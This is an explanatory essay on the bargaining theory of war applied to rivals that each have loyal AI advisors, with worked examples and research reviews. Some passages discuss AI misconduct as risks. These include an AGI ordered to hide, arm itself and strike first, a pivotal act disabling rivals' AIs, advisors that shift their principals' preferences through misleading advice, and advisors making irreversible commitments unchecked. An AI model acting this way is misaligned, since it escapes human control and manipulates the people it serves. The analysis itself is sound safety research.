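# Bargaining and conflict between rivals who each have aligned AI advisors

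## Why do rational rivals ever fight, and what would an AI advisor change?

The bargaining theory of war in political science treats war as a failure to agree. Two sides want the same thing, such as territory, influence or control of a government, and can either settle or fight over it. Because fighting destroys lives and wealth, the theory tries to explain why the two sides did not avoid those losses by settling beforehand on roughly the terms the war would have produced. It can also help us study a newer question, which is whether two rival nations, or two factions inside one nation, would fight more or less often if each had a highly capable AI system that faithfully advised its own side.

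*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gave the theory its standard form. Fearon argued that both sides know before a war starts that fighting will destroy lives and resources, so both would be better off reaching the same outcome without it. This is true even if the losses are small, and even if one side expects to gain a lot. He called this the ex post inefficiency of war ("ex post" means judged afterwards). In his view, most scholars at the time overlooked it when they explained many wars by saying that leaders on both sides thought the gamble was worthwhile and that no settlement existed that both would have preferred. For Fearon, a rationalist explanation of war has to identify what stopped the two sides from making a deal in advance that would have avoided the losses.

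Several familiar explanations fail that test. The absence of a world government means that nothing stops states from fighting, but it does not explain why they would choose war over a less damaging option. A declining power may fear a rising one, but that leaves open why the rising power would not offer concessions to prevent a war. Both sides may expect to gain from war, but that does not explain the war either, because there can still be a deal that each would prefer, as some simple algebra shows.

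### The bargaining range

A and B dispute a prize worth 1. In a settlement, A receives a share x and B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, in the same units as the prize.

A's expected result from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a, so A should accept any share x at least that large. B's expected result is 1 − p − b, so B should accept any settlement where 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − b, which means x ≤ p + b. Every x between p − a and p + b is at least as good as fighting for both sides. These settlements form the bargaining range. Its width is (p + b) − (p − a) = a + b, the total value the war would destroy. Since war always destroys something, the range is never empty.

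Suppose the prize is worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to A and 15 to B. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A needs at least 50, and B will let A have up to 75, so the range runs from 50 to 75. A split of 60 to 40, which matches the odds of victory, leaves A better off than war by 10 and B by 15. A split of 74 to 26 gives A 24 of the 25 saved by avoiding war. Both sides prefer either split to fighting, but they have good reason to disagree about which one to choose.

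A change in the odds moves the range but doesn't narrow it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 95, still 25 wide. A stronger A can expect better terms, but as long as both sides know about the change, it has no more reason to fight than before. Lowering the costs of war does narrow the range. As Fearon points out, the model measures these costs relative to the stakes, so a side that sees little to gain from victory has high costs even if it expects few casualties. A side with more resolve, meaning that it will bear more costs to get its way, therefore has a lower a or b.

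The derivation assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, so an even chance of winning 100 is worth 50 to them. Risk aversion would make the gamble of war less attractive and widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A leader who loves gambling for such stakes could be a problem, but Fearon doubts that many leaders have, with Hitler as a possible exception. The derivation also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize finely enough for some feasible settlement to fall between 50 and 75.

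The remaining assumption, that both sides know the odds, is stronger than Fearon's basic point requires. Two governments may estimate their chances of winning differently, but if they are rational they know that only one probability can be true. They should therefore know that some deal better than war exists, even when they cannot yet tell which deal it is. The model also treats each side as a single actor that suffers the losses from its own wars, so it leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who gain glory from wars in which other people die.

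### Three ways for bargaining to fail

If a bargaining range always exists, something must keep rational rivals from finding a deal inside it, or from relying on the deal once they find it. Fearon thought two explanations were convincing: private information and commitment problems. He accepted indivisible stakes as a logically possible explanation but doubted that they explain many wars.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. It can lead to war because the side that has it also has a motive to lie about it. Without that motive, it could simply tell the other side. In the example, A might not know whether war would cost B 15 or only 5. If the cost is 15, B will let A have up to 75, but if it is 5, B will stop at 65. A can safely demand 65, or demand 75 and risk a war that is worth only 50 to it. If A puts the chance of the higher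 cost at 80 per cent, demanding 75 brings 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70 on average. That is more than 65, so a rational A accepts a one-in-five chance of war.

A can't learn B's costs by asking, because a B with costs of 15 would also claim costs of 5. If A believed the claim, B would keep another 10. Fearon proved more generally that when announcements carry no penalty, they change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. His proof covers cases in which A does not pick its demand at random. A side may also have to hide a military advantage in order to keep it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own reformed army far better than the Russians did, but explaining to them how it planned to win would have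 made winning less likely.

Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Both sides want a deal and understand each other perfectly, but the deal fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. One form leads to pre-emptive war, in which a side attacks now because striking first gives it an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can make a believable promise not to. Another form leads to preventive war, in which a side attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Even if the declining side doesn't fear an invasion, it fears the terms it will have to accept once the balance has shifted, because the rising side cannot commit now to asking for less later.

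When the prize is a source of power, even a small concession may be dangerous. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that it could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wished to avoid it.

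An indivisible stake is a disputed good that cannot be split without destroying its value. If the prize in the example were a throne, the only settlements would be 0 and 100. Neither falls between 50 and 75, and each side would rather fight than go without. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of such a dispute, over which prince should become king of Spain. But Fearon doubts that indivisible goods explain much. Rivals can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots; Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A draw that gives A the throne with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, with no fighting. When states refuse such arrangements, the obstacle is usually domestic politics, which would have stood in the way of having two kings of Spain reign in alternate years, for example. A lottery also works only if the loser honours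 the draw, so the underlying problem with an indivisible stake may be one of commitment.

### What an advisor is, and what it could do

An advisor here is an AI system that a government or faction consults on strategy and may let negotiate for it. Its principal is the person, government or faction it serves. An advisor is aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. It has no obligation to the rival, and it helps its principal conquer a neighbour if the principal wants to. An advisor is superintelligent if it far outperforms the best human experts in all of statecraft, from military forecasting to drafting treaties. A superintelligent advisor to A may still have no access to facts that B keeps secret.

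*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a different problem, conflict between humans and AI systems. In this report, the parties to the dispute are the rival principals, and the AIs are their loyal advisors.

AI could play different roles in such a quarrel. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme and distinguishes AI tools that people use to cooperate from AI agents that need cooperative skills of their own, often because they act on behalf of particular people. It also treats understanding other parties, communicating with them and making commitments to them as separate capabilities. The distinction matters here because an advisor could be excellent at one of these and no help with another.

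The advisor's most modest role is forecasting. It estimates the odds of victory (p) and the costs to each side (a and b), and the leader decides what to do. In the example, a good forecaster would tell A's government that it should not settle for less than 50 and that B will probably fight rather than concede more than 75.

An advisor that negotiates for a leader also exchanges offers with the other side, looks for terms both could accept, and may choose what to reveal and what to hold back. Two such advisors might work through thousands of possible packages in the time human diplomats take to agree on an agenda. Each would still try to get as much of the 25 as it could for its own principal.

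The most far-reaching role is holding power to enforce a deal. The advisor would control something that matters, such as money in escrow or access to weapons, and would use it against whichever side broke the terms. This role is hard to reconcile with alignment as defined above. An advisor that serves only A will punish A's breach only if A has given up the ability to stop the punishment. Otherwise, B has only A's word. For B to rely on it, the advisor would have to enforce the agreement even against A's wishes, so it would no longer serve only A.

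*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how very rapid AI progress could lead to all-out war, suggests a possible use for AI against each of Fearon's causes. AI systems might act as arms inspectors, confirming certain key facts about one side's forces without revealing too much else. They might find clever deals where a stake only looks indivisible. An AI agent that both sides understood might also serve as a fair arbiter, with enough authority to enforce a treaty that no existing power could enforce. The essay cautions that the world is a long way from being able to trust such an arbiter, and that the dangers of rapid AI progress are likely, by default, to arrive before the remedies are strong and trusted.

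*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) traces bargaining failures of this kind to the parties' strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, and concludes that general advances in AI may not solve them by default. In the numerical example, A made no mistake when it demanded 75 and accepted a one-in-five chance of war, and a more capable advisor with the same information would have recommended the same demand. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that when states race to build superintelligence, private information and especially commitment problems would add to a significant risk of war before any state succeeds.

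The advisor's overall effect on war therefore depends on which of the three causes its role affects, and whether it weakens or worsens them. A forecast changes what one principal believes, which could matter a great deal for mutual optimism, where each side expects to do better in a war than the other side thinks it will. But it doesn't make the rival's promises more reliable. A negotiator can look for trades, though it has the same motive to bluff as its principal. Enforcing agreements would directly address the commitment problem, if the rivals were ever willing to give an advisor the power to do it.

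## If both advisors are capable and aligned, is peace not already secured?

Some people who think about bargaining between AIs argue that capable, aligned advisors would be enough to secure peace. War wastes resources, and in their view two sides fight only when they disagree about how a war would turn out. If they disagree, at least one of them holds a false belief that will do it serious harm. Sufficiently rational agents would not make that mistake. They would agree on the likely outcome, divide the disputed resources in that proportion and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In the earlier example, they would take the 60 to 40 split.

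Critics of this argument cite Fearon's point that rivals may hide what they know or have no reason to trust each other's promises. Defenders think that clever enough agents could get around both problems. Suppose A claims to have a secret weapon and wants a larger share because of it, but showing B the weapon would make it useless. B could bind itself in advance to give A a larger share if an agreed inspection confirms the claim. The two sides could also simulate the war and bind themselves to accept the result. Defenders say that since both sides would gain, agents that fail to find such an arrangement do predictably worse than they could, and we should not call them rational.

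This defence includes the ability to make binding promises in its definition of "rational". The conclusion then follows almost automatically, but we learn little from it about an advisor that forecasts and plans very well yet can't prove to a rival that its side will keep its word. The inspection is also hard to set up. A gives something away by announcing that it has a secret advantage, and both sides must trust the inspector. Rivals who don't trust each other enough to settle may also lack the trust to agree on one.

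### Why capability may not be enough

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, have developed a more systematic reply. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series of posts, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask whether AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level) would avoid costly conflict with each other without any special effort by their designers.

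The second post, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, examines the causes of conflict. Clifton calls a conflict costly if it is inefficient in Fearon's sense. An agent is rational if it chooses whatever gives it the best result on average, given its beliefs. Clifton takes two causes from Fearon, private information and commitment problems, and treats disputes over indivisible stakes mostly as commitment problems. He adds miscoordination, which is missing from Fearon's list. In miscoordination, a peaceful settlement is available and nothing prevents the two sides from keeping it, but each guesses wrongly about what the other will demand.

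The example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Both sides know that war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Each must choose its demand without seeing the other's. A can demand 70 or 55, and B can demand 45 or 30. If only one side makes its higher demand, it gets that amount and the other takes the rest. If both make their lower demands, they split the remaining 15 equally, so A ends up with 62.5 and B with 37.5. If both make their higher demands, the total is 115, which is more than the 100 available, and they fight.

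Suppose each side thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will be content with less. Insisting then brings A an average of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62, while being content brings 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 55 = 59.5. For B, the averages are 37 and 34.5. Both do better on average by insisting, so both insist and they go to war. Neither side had a secret about its strength or costs, and neither expected the other to break a deal. A more accurate forecast of the war would not have helped, because both already knew the odds. A forecast of the rival's demand would help, but the rival's advisor is also trying to forecast its opponent's demand, and what each side should demand depends on what it expects from the other.

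Clifton argues informally that this list of causes is complete, apart from a few implausible cases. He starts with rivals who know everything relevant about each other, can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots together. According to a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues, such rivals can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. So if fully informed rivals have no peaceful equilibrium, they must lack either conditional promises or a joint lottery. If they are not fully informed, the cause may be private information and whatever keeps them from revealing it. The remaining possibility is that a peaceful equilibrium exists and the rivals fail to reach it.

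More capable AI could still weaken some of these causes. An AI might give its rival a copy of itself to examine, or two AIs might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Governments have nothing comparable. Clifton gives three reasons why such methods might come too late to prevent a war.

One obstacle is competitive pressure. Designing an AI that a rival can understand may be slow and difficult, and a side that takes the time to do it could fall dangerously far behind. Clifton thinks this is most likely early on, while several AI systems are gaining power at once.

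AIs may also become able to start a destructive war some time before they can examine a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. Until they can do those things, they may be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment. For example, an advisor could be very good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's defences but have no way to reassure that enemy.

The third reason is that computation has limits. A very complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that a rival could find it out only by running simulations that take a lot of computation, and even then the rival might be unable to verify that it had simulated the real system. Clifton's example is a meeting between vast AI civilisations in the far future. Present-day governments are much simpler, so this reason matters less for them than the other two, competitive pressure and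 the wrong order of capabilities. Those two problems may be temporary, but they can still cause a war.

Miscoordination could still lead to war even if all of these obstacles were removed. Even with perfect disclosure and perfectly reliable promises, a side may have to commit itself before it knows what the other has committed to. But we can't infer from a list of possible causes how common such wars would be. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the real disagreements to be about how likely and how large these conflicts are.

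### Wars that no principal would endorse

None of this depends on whether the AIs are aligned, and alignment might seem to be a second safeguard against war. Even an advisor that could blunder into war is trying to do what its principal wants, and most principals do not want a ruinous war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the series, examines this safeguard. Its term "intent alignment" means the same as "aligned" here.

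The post separates conflicts that principals would endorse from conflicts they would not. A conflict is unendorsed if it results from decisions that none of the principals would have approved of after proper reflection, judged from the time when they deployed their AIs. A war can therefore be unendorsed even if a leader agreed to it when it began. For example, a president might sign the order because months of misleading advice had slowly convinced her that war was necessary. Clifton and colleagues admit that "proper reflection" is a vague standard, but see no way to do without it.

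Some leaders would reflect carefully and still choose to fight for their neighbour's territory. Clifton and colleagues leave such wars out because they stem from human motives, not the AI's design. That makes sense for deciding what technical research to do, but the question of whether aligned advisors would secure peace has to include these wars, and alignment offers no protection against them.

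A's earlier decision to demand 75, at a one-in-five risk of war, is harder to classify. A took the risk knowingly and might defend the choice even if war followed. But on reflection, A might wish it had used an advisor that could exchange proof with B's advisor and make the risk unnecessary.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that aligned AIs would fight a war their principals do not endorse only if the AIs lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their principals want. Consulting the principals must also fail to prevent the war.

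A lack of skill could be any of the failures described above, such as an inability to prove a fact to a rival. A misunderstanding can be about something as basic as how bad a war would be. Suppose A's advisor studies years of warlike speeches and concludes that A would put its losses in a war at only 2, when the true figure is 10. The advisor will then value war at 58 instead of 50, and reject an offer of 55 that A would gladly have accepted. Clifton points out that human preferences are especially hard to learn in disputes, because people's behaviour there depends on their beliefs about their opponents and reflects biases, some of which make them more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection.

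An advisor may also misunderstand how its principal wants to think about bargaining. For example, a government may know how much it values a province but have no view on whether its advisor should ever commit it to a demand before talks begin.

Consultation should catch many such mistakes. Asking A whether it would accept 55 takes a minute, and an aligned advisor should check before doing anything it can't undo. But Clifton and colleagues describe situations where checking would not help. The designers may already have settled on a type of system that cannot solve problems of information or commitment, leaving the principal no good option by the time of the crisis. The AI may have changed its principal's preferences without meaning to, so that the principal approves a decision he would once have rejected. Or some catastrophe may leave the principal unable to answer.

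Even a sensible safety rule can make the last of these worse. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. One proposed way to make threats less harmful is to give an AI an extra, harmless goal, so that rivals threaten that goal instead of what its principal cares about. If a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt such a goal, even if its developers would have wanted it to.

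Speed is another obstacle. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs that faithfully serve different people will have conflicting aims, because those people do. It warns that the AIs would act on those aims too quickly for any existing human procedure to settle the conflict. The risk grows with the authority the principals have handed over, so it is much greater for a government that lets its advisor make binding demands than for one that reserves every such decision for itself.

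### Would several obedient superintelligences be stable?

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the people in charge of the first AGIs to make them follow orders, partly because those people like power and partly because he thinks obedience is easier to build than good values. The first group to succeed could use its AGI to stop anyone else from building one, which AI safety researchers call a pivotal act. If AI progress is fairly slow, Herd thinks this would be difficult and could lead to nuclear war. Without a pivotal act, more and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later one of these people may order an AGI to hide, build its own factories and develop new weapons until it can win by surprise. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably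 wins.

The danger depends on the size of the advantage from striking first. Suppose that in the running example A's chance of victory would be 0.9 if A struck first and 0.3 if B did. Striking first is then worth 90 − 10 = 80 to A and 70 − 15 = 55 to B. Together they would need 135 to agree not to strike, but the prize is worth only 100. Both would still prefer a reliable peace to being attacked first, but each would gain by breaking it.

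One reader pointed out a tension between the essay's claims that a first attack usually wins and that a pivotal act is very hard, since anyone who can defeat all rivals by surprise can also stop them from building AGIs. Herd agreed that both would take the same capabilities, but replied that success could still be difficult and bloody. He also worried that decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor would tend to strike first.

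Another reader doubted that attackers would have such a large advantage. Biological weapons may favour attack that strongly, but that doesn't mean every other kind of conflict does. This is probably the most important objection, because the rest of the argument is much weaker without a large advantage for surprise. Herd doesn't measure that advantage and only makes the general claim that explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to stop.

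Another reply was that every participant would have superhuman advice, so the advisors would warn their principals if a race to strike first would obviously end in disaster and a cooperative approach existed. This would help leaders who had failed to see the danger, but it would do less for those who already saw it. Players in a prisoner's dilemma know that they would both do better by cooperating. They need a reason to believe that the other will cooperate, which a warning does not provide.

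Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. Herd notes that deterrence has held so far, but with only nine nuclear powers. One reader thought that more powers might make it stronger, since the others would have reason to unite against an aggressor. Herd still thought that a handful of superintelligences under different governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. He had also become more inclined to expect the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act before others caught up. Two rivals don't face the problem of growing numbers, but if the leader tried to shut down the other side's AI, that could start the war.

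### Could aligned assistants solve this later?

If aligned advisors will be so capable, perhaps humans should leave these problems to them. The advisors could do years of bargaining research in a short time and tell their principals how to avoid each kind of failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of this objection. Its post recommends giving low priority to questions that can safely wait for AI assistants and thinking more about how people should use those assistants.

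Some decisions may have to be made before the advisors understand bargaining well. If an advisor binds its principal to a bad demand in its first month, a better theory of bargaining in its second can't undo this. Early choices can also affect later reasoning, for instance if a government's first advisor persuades it that any flexibility invites exploitation. Clifton therefore sets a more modest goal for current research than solving bargaining. It should give the first teams of humans and aligned AIs a good enough starting point to avoid catastrophic commitments and improve from there.

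DiGiovanni takes up the same issue in his agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how two sides bargain that leave both better off, whatever their original strategies were. In one example, which resembles an idea from the simple argument for peace, the two sides bargain as before, but if talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni agrees that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use such methods without being told to, but he calls this "not overwhelmingly likely" because humans or early AIs might first make commitments that rule the methods out. One side might also refuse to take part for fear that the other would demand more once failed talks no longer meant a real war.

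DiGiovanni adds that his group has found current AI models mostly poor at reasoning about these methods, even when given a lot of background material. The group calls this evidence anecdotal, and models may improve quickly. But he thinks it is unclear whether general progress in AI will lead models to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. The group therefore plans to test models for this weakness and to write guidance for AI companies before their systems negotiate over anything important.

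## Would rival advisors agree on who would win a war?

In the running example, both governments put A's chance of winning at 0.6. Suppose instead that A's government puts it at 0.7 and B's at 0.4. A then values war at 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and won't settle for less. B thinks it would win with probability 0.6, so it values war at 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 and will let A have at most 55. That is less than A will accept, so they fight, even though the war will destroy as much as before.

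A estimates its own chance of winning at p_A, and B estimates A's chance at p_B. A will accept no less than 100 × p_A − 10, and B will grant at most 100 × p_B + 15, so a deal is possible only if 100 × (p_A − p_B) is at most 10 + 15. In general, the bargaining range closes when the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the joint costs of war. Here the gap is 0.3, but a deal requires a gap of at most 0.25.

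Rival advisors therefore don't have to agree exactly. If A's advisor persuaded its government to lower its estimate of winning from 0.7 to 0.6, A would accept 50, and both sides would prefer any settlement between 50 and 55 to war, even though their estimates would still differ by 0.2. When war is more destructive, a deal is possible despite more disagreement. If the two sides expected to lose 80 between them, only a gap larger than 0.8 would rule out a deal.

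Political scientists call this kind of disagreement mutual optimism. It can exist even when one side thinks it will probably lose. If A put its own chance of winning at 0.45 and B put A's chance at 0.15, the gap would again be 0.3. According to *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011), the historian Geoffrey Blainey held that when a crisis ends in war, the usual reason is that the two sides disagree about what they could win by force. If Blainey was right, advisors that gave both governments the same forecast would remove a very common cause of war.

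### The case for convergence

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that rival advisors would agree on who would win a war. He imagined rival groups each training an AI system purely to predict events accurately, then using interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what the system treats as true. Shulman expects all these systems to give the same answers, for the same reason that scientists of every religion accept plate tectonics. The answers would become a Schelling point, a choice that people can settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to settle on it too.

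Most of his examples come from domestic politics, but he also had countries in mind. He thought unbiased forecasts would help most with questions that data can never fully settle. If the best estimate is 70 per cent, people who find the conclusion convenient may act as though it were certain, while their opponents act as though it were impossible. Who would win a war is such a question. If an advisor kept its principal's estimate of victory at 60 per cent when the generals wanted to hear 90, it could prevent a war that would have resulted from overconfidence rather than from secrets or broken promises.

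Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's forces makes peace more likely when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders and their human advisors often overstate how precise their information is, which can make war more likely. According to Schub, this error is most common when the officials who run a country's diplomacy don't help make the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. An AI advisor could correct it fairly easily, because training a forecaster for accuracy penalizes false precision.

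Shulman's argument requires each party to be able to verify that its system is honest, either directly or through people it trusts. He called this condition a potentially critical "linchpin". Leaders are well placed to verify their own advisors, because they can have loyal experts build or audit them. If A and B each run their own system and both get 0.6, neither has to trust the other's system.

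But the principal has to want an accurate answer. Shulman worried that an authoritarian party might use an AI system to select the most loyal officials, and so end up with leaders who believe the party line. If such a government trained its advisor to share its faith in victory, the advisor couldn't correct it. Shulman's best guess, though, was that AI would greatly improve people's understanding of the world, and that most people would converge on the truth about empirical questions where there is one.

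### When two honest forecasters must agree

Rival advisors would have different evidence about who would win a war, since each would read its own side's secret files. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when people with different information must still agree. Suppose two rational people have a common prior, that is, they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private information. Suppose also that their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Then the two estimates must be equal, so the two people cannot, in Aumann's phrase, "agree to disagree."

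For example, A may or may not have a secret weapon, and B may or may not have secret defences. Before either side looks at its own files, both consider the four combinations equally likely and agree on A's chance of winning in each.

| | B has no secret defences | B has secret defences |
|---|---|---|
| A has no secret weapon | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| A has a secret weapon | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Suppose A has the weapon and B has the defences. A knows only about the weapon, so it averages 0.85 and 0.55 and puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. B knows only about its defences, so it averages 0.25 and 0.55 and puts A's chance at 0.4. These are the two estimates that closed the bargaining range, and neither side made a mistake in reaching them.

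Now suppose both advisors truthfully announce their estimates. An A without the weapon would have said 0.4, so when B hears 0.7, it knows the weapon exists and moves to 0.55. A learns about the defences in the same way and also moves to 0.55. A will now accept as little as 45 and B will concede up to 70, so the range is again 25 wide. In a more complicated case, the advisors might have to exchange revised estimates several times before agreeing.

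The example also shows why Aumann's conditions are hard to meet. Announcing the estimate revealed the secret, which A may have good military reasons to keep. Even without the weapon, A would like to announce 0.7, so B has little reason to believe a number it can't check.

Better AI could do more to supply the common prior. If Shulman's argument is right, systems trained for accuracy on the same public record would start with roughly the same prior. If two governments trained their advisors on different military doctrines, the advisors might not share a prior, and they could still disagree after exchanging every file they had.

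### Can rational rivals both be optimistic?

Even if the advisors never exchange estimates, each can learn something from the other side's willingness to fight. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses this idea to argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states. The paper illustrates the argument with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can then bet on who rolled higher if both agree to, and each pays a small fee if they bet.

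If Alice thinks only about her own roll, she will bet with a 4, 5 or 6, and so will Bob. But then Alice should realise that Bob bets only when he has at least a 4. If she has a 4, the best she can do is tie, so she should refuse. Bob reasons the same way, so both now bet only with a 5 or 6. But then a 5 can at best tie, so they refuse with a 5 too. If both bet only with a 6, they would pay the fee for a certain tie, so they never bet.

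Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. They assume that the two states have a common prior, that both draw every inference their information allows, and that war is a public event, so both know when it is about to happen. War also requires both sides to stand firm, because either can choose a peaceful settlement instead. Across all the situations in which war would occur, A's average chance of winning must be at least its average share from settling plus its cost of fighting, or A would have settled. The same is true of B. The two chances of winning sum to 1, and so do the two shares, so adding the conditions would make 1 at least 1 plus the costs of war. That is impossible, so war cannot occur under these assumptions.

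Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news or fail to draw inferences from silence. It can fail if the two sides start with different priors for reasons other than private information. Shared priors therefore matter more for rival advisors than flawless reasoning.

Slantchev and Tarar think the theorem leaves out how optimism leads to war. In their account, an optimistic side risks war to get better terms. Suppose A would beat a weak B with probability 0.6 and a strong B with probability 0.4, and does not know which it faces. A weak B will let A have 75, and a strong B only 55. If A demands 75 and B is strong, they fight a war worth 30 to A. Compared with demanding 55, demanding 75 gains A 20 if B is weak and loses it 25 if B is strong. Demanding 75 is therefore better for A on average if A thinks the chance of a strong B is below 20 ÷ (20 + 25),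 or about 0.44. An A this optimistic demands 75, and war follows if B is strong. This is the same kind of gamble as in the earlier example about B's costs, but here A is uncertain about B's strength.

Fey and Ramsay had already objected to explanations of this kind. They argued that once B refuses, A knows that B is strong and would rather take 55 than fight. If the two governments had a hot line, A would call and lower its demand. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this argument holds only if B has just two possible levels of strength. With three, A learns from a refusal that B is not weak, but A may still be confident enough to make another demand that the strongest B would reject.

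They also deny that a hot line would work as Fey and Ramsay suggest. They model a dispute in which the side happy with the status quo can always reopen talks, and the other side cannot attack while it does so. War never happens in this model, but the satisfied side never concedes anything, because it has no reason to. In real crises, a government that is tired of talking can attack without its rival's consent. This seems to be the 2007 theorem's weakest point as a guide to actual wars, although Fey and Ramsay meant its assumptions to isolate one cause and did not claim that every crisis satisfies them.

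Fey and Ramsay's later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), lets either side start a war alone. They found that war could then occur when only one side was optimistic, or even when neither was, and that two optimistic sides sometimes settled. They compare mutual optimism to the presence of two students in a shared office where the light is on. Either student could have switched it on, so the presence of both does not explain it. They also object that only one side has private information in Slantchev and Tarar's model, so optimism there cannot really be mutual.

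Much of this dispute is about what to call the cause. Both pairs of authors accept that private information about strength can lead to war when either side can attack. But the dice game shows one mistake that good advisors should prevent. If A's government is confident because of a secret, its advisor should ask why B is also willing to fight and lower its estimate of A's chances accordingly.

It is less clear how far it should lower the estimate. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that a state may attack because it has good intelligence about the balance of power or because it has high resolve, and its rival can't easily tell which. In the dice game, if Bob sometimes bet on a 2 because he enjoys betting, Alice would learn much less from his willingness to play. Debs argues that something like this happened in July 1914. Russian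 officials arguably doubted that they would win but preferred war anyway, and when Russia mobilised, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated.

### What better forecasts leave in place

Better models remove disagreement that comes from error, such as wishful thinking or a failure to consider why the enemy is willing to fight. Disagreement that comes from secret capabilities can remain, because the other side's advisor lacks the facts. In the table above, B's advisor could not work out from public evidence whether A has the weapon, however intelligent it was. A sufficiently clever analyst will infer some secrets, but a government can also use its own advisor to find and close the leaks that reveal them.

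Whether advisors can design a negotiation that always avoids war while the secrets stay hidden depends partly on what the secrets are. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, studied every possible bargaining procedure in which either side can always walk away and fight. If the states are unsure only about each other's costs of war, some of these procedures always keep the peace. If they are unsure about each other's strength and the costs of war are low, every such procedure carries some risk of war.

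The table shows why no procedure can rule out war in this example. If a procedure never led to war, A could pretend to have the weapon at no risk, so A's average share would have to be the same whether or not it had the weapon. With the weapon, A expects 60 from war, so this share must be at least 60. B could likewise pretend to have secret defences, with which it expects 45 from war, so A's average share can be at most 55. No procedure can meet both requirements. Fey and Ramsay note that an outside power could solve the problem with a subsidy, and here a subsidy of 5 would be enough. The advisors could also solve it if they could prove what their sides had.

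Private information about strength can also matter in a dispute between very unequal rivals. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, models two states that bargain, may fight, and then bargain again if neither has won. The strong state makes a harsh offer, hoping that the weak state will collapse in the first battle and that concessions will never be needed. The weak state refuses, hoping to survive that battle and then outlast an enemy that may lack the resolve to go on. Debs uses the model to explain the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945. Two advisors could agree on how many ships and factories each side has and still each think their own side could win, because the strong state's advisor is counting on the enemy's weakness in the first battle and the weak state's advisor is counting on the enemy's unwillingness to fight a long war.

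Governments also create uncertainty on purpose. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study models in which two states start with no private information, invest in their militaries, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. The states have reasons to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

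The last example in which B could be strong or weak shows one such reason. If A knows that B is weak, it demands 75 and leaves B with 25. If A thinks there is an even chance that B is strong, it demands only 55, so a weak B keeps 45, which is 20 more than if A knew it was weak. An aligned advisor to a weak B would therefore recommend secrecy. If A's advisor became better at estimating strength from satellite images and budgets, B would have reason to spend more on hiding its weakness, so better forecasting might not bring the two estimates closer together.

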